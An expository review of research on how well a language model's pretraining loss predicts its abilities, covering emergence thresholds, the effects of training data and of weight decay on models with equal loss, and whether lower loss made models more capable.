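The best-known evidence that loss is a good guide to a model's abilities comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture for all three. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against training loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

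On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to rise. Two of the four, MMLU and C-Eval, contain multiple-choice exam questions. The others are GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its Chinese translation.

A threshold like this can come from the way researchers score a test. Accuracy counts a nearly right answer the same as any other wrong answer, so steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the probabilities, improved even at losses above the threshold, but a model can improve it just by replacing confident guesses with equal probabilities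 for all four options.

Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, mostly followed the same curves. None did much better than chance on the four hard datasets, so the evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three training runs. Du and colleagues also took figures for Meta's LLaMA models from published plots, which covered six easier tests. Models of different sizes again followed one trend, except that the largest did worse than the others at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. Smoothing in the plots may have caused this difference.

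In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in transformers with only a few million parameters. Each training sequence mixed segments from several series of points. Within a series, the same hidden rotation or reflection turned each point into the next. Every segment began with a label, and a series kept the same label when it resumed. To predict the first point after a label, a network had to use the label to recall the right series. For later points, it could instead identify the series from the point it had just seen.

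Larger networks learned both skills after fewer examples, but the loss at which the skills appeared hardly depended on size. All four networks began improving at continuing a resumed series when their loss, here a squared error, was a little above 0.1, and they learned to restart a series from its label at about 0.065. In one version of the test, the smallest network learned to restart a series at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

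Daniels and colleagues also looked at how a network did this. The network used the label mainly to predict the first point, although the label contained enough information for it to identify the series once and keep track of it for the whole segment. When the researchers replaced the label with that of another series, the first prediction went wrong but later ones hardly changed. They then chose series that all reached the same point just after the label, so that the point no longer identified the series. The network now predicted the first point correctly but did badly on later ones, although the label was still there. When the researchers removed as many connections as they could while roughly preserving each skill, 200 remained for the first point and 40 for the second, with none in common. The low loss came from two separate methods, neither of which involved keeping a reliable record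 of the current series.

Later work has made thresholds look less regular. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 transformers of each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, depending on the random seed. The proportion of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A single run of each size can therefore show either a sharp jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds.

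*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data on how test performance changes with pretraining loss. Only 39% of cases closely followed a linear trend, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. These findings are consistent with Du and colleagues' main result. A threshold is a departure from a linear trend, and models with equal loss can have equal scores whatever the shape of the curve relating loss to score.

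### How training data change what a loss means

Du and colleagues used one collection of training text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied both the training text and the model, and compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and on the correct answers to test questions. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the relation between the two losses, and the tokenizer and architecture had little effect. Changing the training data shifted the relation substantially.

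The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for educational quality, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Architecture and training data | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on PIQA answers | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
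| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on C4 has more than twice the loss on MMLU answers, though it does slightly better on PIQA. Models trained on the same data have much more similar results, even though Mamba and Llama work quite differently. Even so, the two FineWeb-Edu models, which have the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, differ by 0.46 in their loss on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. The models are also weak, and Mamba never beat chance on the harder version of that test, so the study compares losses on answers more than abilities.

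Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the *perplexity–capability correspondence*. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss in nats, so a loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9.) They assume, without testing it, that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when their perplexity is equal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a possible exception, a 2024 method that adds layers to a model during training and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

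*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady et al., 2025) provides a sharper counterexample to a universal threshold. Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B, which had learned mostly from English, on Basque text. They trained one version only on Basque and another on a mixture with 20% English. The two had almost identical perplexity on new Basque text throughout training. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the version trained with English improved by 8 points on Basque tests, while the other never made a comparable gain.

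Berti and colleagues attribute the gap in test scores to the Basque-only model's loss of the ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as finding the largest number in a list. That model lost the ability almost completely within the first 2,000 steps, before the gap appeared, while the other model kept over 94% of it. Including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to restore the later improvement. Averaging the model's parameters over the course of training also restored the improvement without any English, and kept the parameters closer to their original values.

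These two models had equal loss only on Basque text. The Basque-only model presumably had a higher loss on English, so the models' losses might have differed on a test set that included English. Any comparison at equal loss depends on the text researchers use to measure the loss.

The proportions of a mixture matter too. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Gu and colleagues mixed web text with made-up biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as having limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces the loss most. If loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning falls as

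$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, a model ten times as large would learn facts roughly 20 times as rare. Two models could have nearly the same loss on web text even though one had learned the biographies and the other had learned almost none of them, because biographies were above the critical share in the first model's training mixture and below it in the second's.

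### Equal loss with the same data

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences even between networks with equal loss trained on the same data. They used three kinds of artificial text: sentences from a random grammar, sequences from a hidden Markov model, and text generated by Meta's language model OPT. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could tell how close each network's loss was to the lowest possible value. The networks were trained to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next word.

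Liu and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the networks' hidden vectors to do other tasks, such as identifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure. Among networks with almost the same loss, larger ones improved the results by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text. Continuing to train a network after its loss had stopped falling also improved the results.

The table shows results for two classification tasks on the grammar text, where the loss floor is 3.196 nats. The network in the middle row had an extra training objective meant to make its hidden vectors less useful for other tasks.

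| Source of the vectors | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

For the lookup table, the researchers gave the classifier the true probabilities in place of hidden vectors. The table has zero reducible loss but the worst results, so the tiny differences in loss can't explain the ranking. The grammar was easier to recover from the ordinary network's hidden vectors than from the correct predictions, although a model doesn't need such vectors to reach the minimum loss.

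Liu and colleagues explain the differences by what happens after training reaches the floor. The average gradient there is zero, but text is random, so individual examples still push the parameters in different directions. The pushes are strongest where the loss curves most steeply. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and let $\Gamma$ be the set of networks with the lowest possible loss. With a very small learning rate, the noise moves the parameters $\theta$ slowly through this set according to

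$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac14\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient along $\Gamma$ and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$ is a measure of total curvature. Training therefore drifts towards *flat* optima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss least. On the grammar text, networks with less curvature did better. As size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy on one task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. This is only a correlation, and the theorem covers plain gradient descent on random examples, while the experiments used a modified version called AdamW.

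Liu and colleagues also analysed a simple language of matching brackets. A one-layer transformer can fill in a missing bracket perfectly by counting the brackets of each kind. It can do equally well by combining many random features, which amounts to memorising the answers. They prove that the flattest solution is the one that counts, and that it also works on strings with unequal numbers of brackets. This gives a reason why training might produce a general rule rather than memorisation when both have the same loss. However, the proof doesn't show that training on the bracket language would reach the flattest solution.

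Related differences appear in models trained on natural text. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied *weight decay*, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each one further on tasks such as medical and mathematical reasoning. A model with 1 billion parameters and the usual weight decay of 0.1 reached a loss of 2.6088 nats per token. Raising the weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the loss to 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both of these models did noticeably better than the first after the further training.

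The largest of these differences in loss, 0.098 nats per token, is substantial. It is about 0.02 nats per byte, since this family's tokenizer averages 4.79 characters per token on web text. That is more than the central estimate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's entire reducible loss on recent web text, although the two figures come from different texts. In Han and colleagues' experiments, which included at most ten models of each kind, models with lower loss still usually got better results.

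Han and colleagues found that linear classifiers could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from the hidden vectors of models with higher weight decay. As in Liu and colleagues' study, networks with similar losses differed in how easily their hidden vectors could be used for other tasks. Neither study shows that the models predicted ordinary text in different ways before the further training.

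*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. The researchers trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same starting point, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. They changed how fast the output layer learned in two of the models and shortened the initial warm-up period in another. The final losses were close, ranging from 3.350 to 3.405 nats. However, the output layer's token vectors were twice as long on average in the model where that layer learned fastest as in the one where it learned slowest. The output layer's features also peaked earlier in the fastest model, at a median of step 32, compared with step 128 in the slowest.

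He and colleagues write that models with similar final losses need not be identical. They also warn against reading much into the length of the vectors, because the preceding normalisation step can cancel a change in length. The experiment therefore shows that the models had different parameters and training histories, but not that they had different abilities at the end of training.

### What a threshold in one family implies

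Du and colleagues' models shared their training text, tokenizer, architecture and training method. Models trained this way began to answer exam questions when their loss reached about 2.2. To show that no model could reach that loss without this ability, researchers would have to look for exceptions, for example by removing text that resembles exam questions from the training data. Elhady and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each found such exceptions in their own settings.

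The threshold of 2.2 probably has exceptions too, because failing on rare tokens barely raises the average loss. Suppose one token in 200 depends on the knowledge and reasoning that MMLU tests, and a model without them has to guess among four equally likely options. If it otherwise matched a model with a loss of 2.19, its loss would be about 2.197, still below the threshold.

Training is unlikely to produce such a model by accident, because the same text and training steps that lower the loss also teach the abilities. Berti and colleagues suspect such a common cause and note that Du and colleagues' evidence is correlational. Within one model family, researchers can lower the loss only by training a larger model or training for longer, and either change affects many abilities at once.

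A model can also have an ability despite a high loss. A network trained mostly on arithmetic, for example, could be good at sums while having a very high loss on news articles. Developers can still use a loss threshold to predict when the next model from the same training recipe will gain an ability. They can't apply the 2.2 threshold to another recipe, because its value depends on the tokenizer and the text.

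An ability can also appear inside a network before it shows in test scores. Using the hidden vectors of Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512 the classifiers were almost always right, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance, because its output layer hadn't yet learned to use the information. This delay probably doesn't explain the threshold at 2.2, since it was mostly confined to the first 1% or so of training, and Du and colleagues first tested their models after that. But it means that a model can first represent the information it needs for a correct answer at a higher loss than the one at which it starts to answer correctly.

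### Whether lower loss made models smarter

In 2021, nostalgebraist doubted that feasible reductions in loss would make models smarter fast enough to matter. Du and colleagues' results count against this doubt because their models, which had no training beyond pretraining, began to solve maths problems once their loss fell below 2.2. According to Du and colleagues, people had previously thought these problems impossible for pretrained language models. Loss wasn't the only factor, since the prompts included examples with step-by-step working, which encouraged the models to reason in the same way.

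Later models made much larger gains. Berti and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, solved 96.4% of the GSM8K problems. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 87.7% of a set of PhD-level science questions, outscoring human experts. Models released since then are much more capable.

Developers didn't need to reach the entropy of text to get these abilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which is newer than both of those models, probably still has some reducible loss, although the floor is uncertain. The pessimistic version of nostalgebraist's worry was that most of the abilities people care about come only with the very last reductions in loss. That was wrong about these abilities, though it could still be right about others.

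Lower loss also brought gains that we wouldn't usually call intelligence. Berti and colleagues describe a study that correlated the Pythia models' answers with how often related phrases occurred together in the training text. As the models got larger, this correlation grew weaker on maths problems and translation but stronger on trivia questions, which suggests that they were memorising more facts.

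It is much harder to tell how much of the later progress came from lower pretraining loss. Reasoning models such as o3 are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and they do extra computation before answering. Both can improve a model's results without changing the base model's pretraining loss. Berti and colleagues also describe a comparison of leaderboard results for thousands of models, which found significant differences between models with and without further training.

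To separate these causes, researchers would need to give base models with different losses the same further training and the same amount of computation at run time. Han and colleagues did the training part on a small scale, using worked solutions instead of reinforcement learning. In four of the five groups of models they compared, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best at reasoning tasks after this training.
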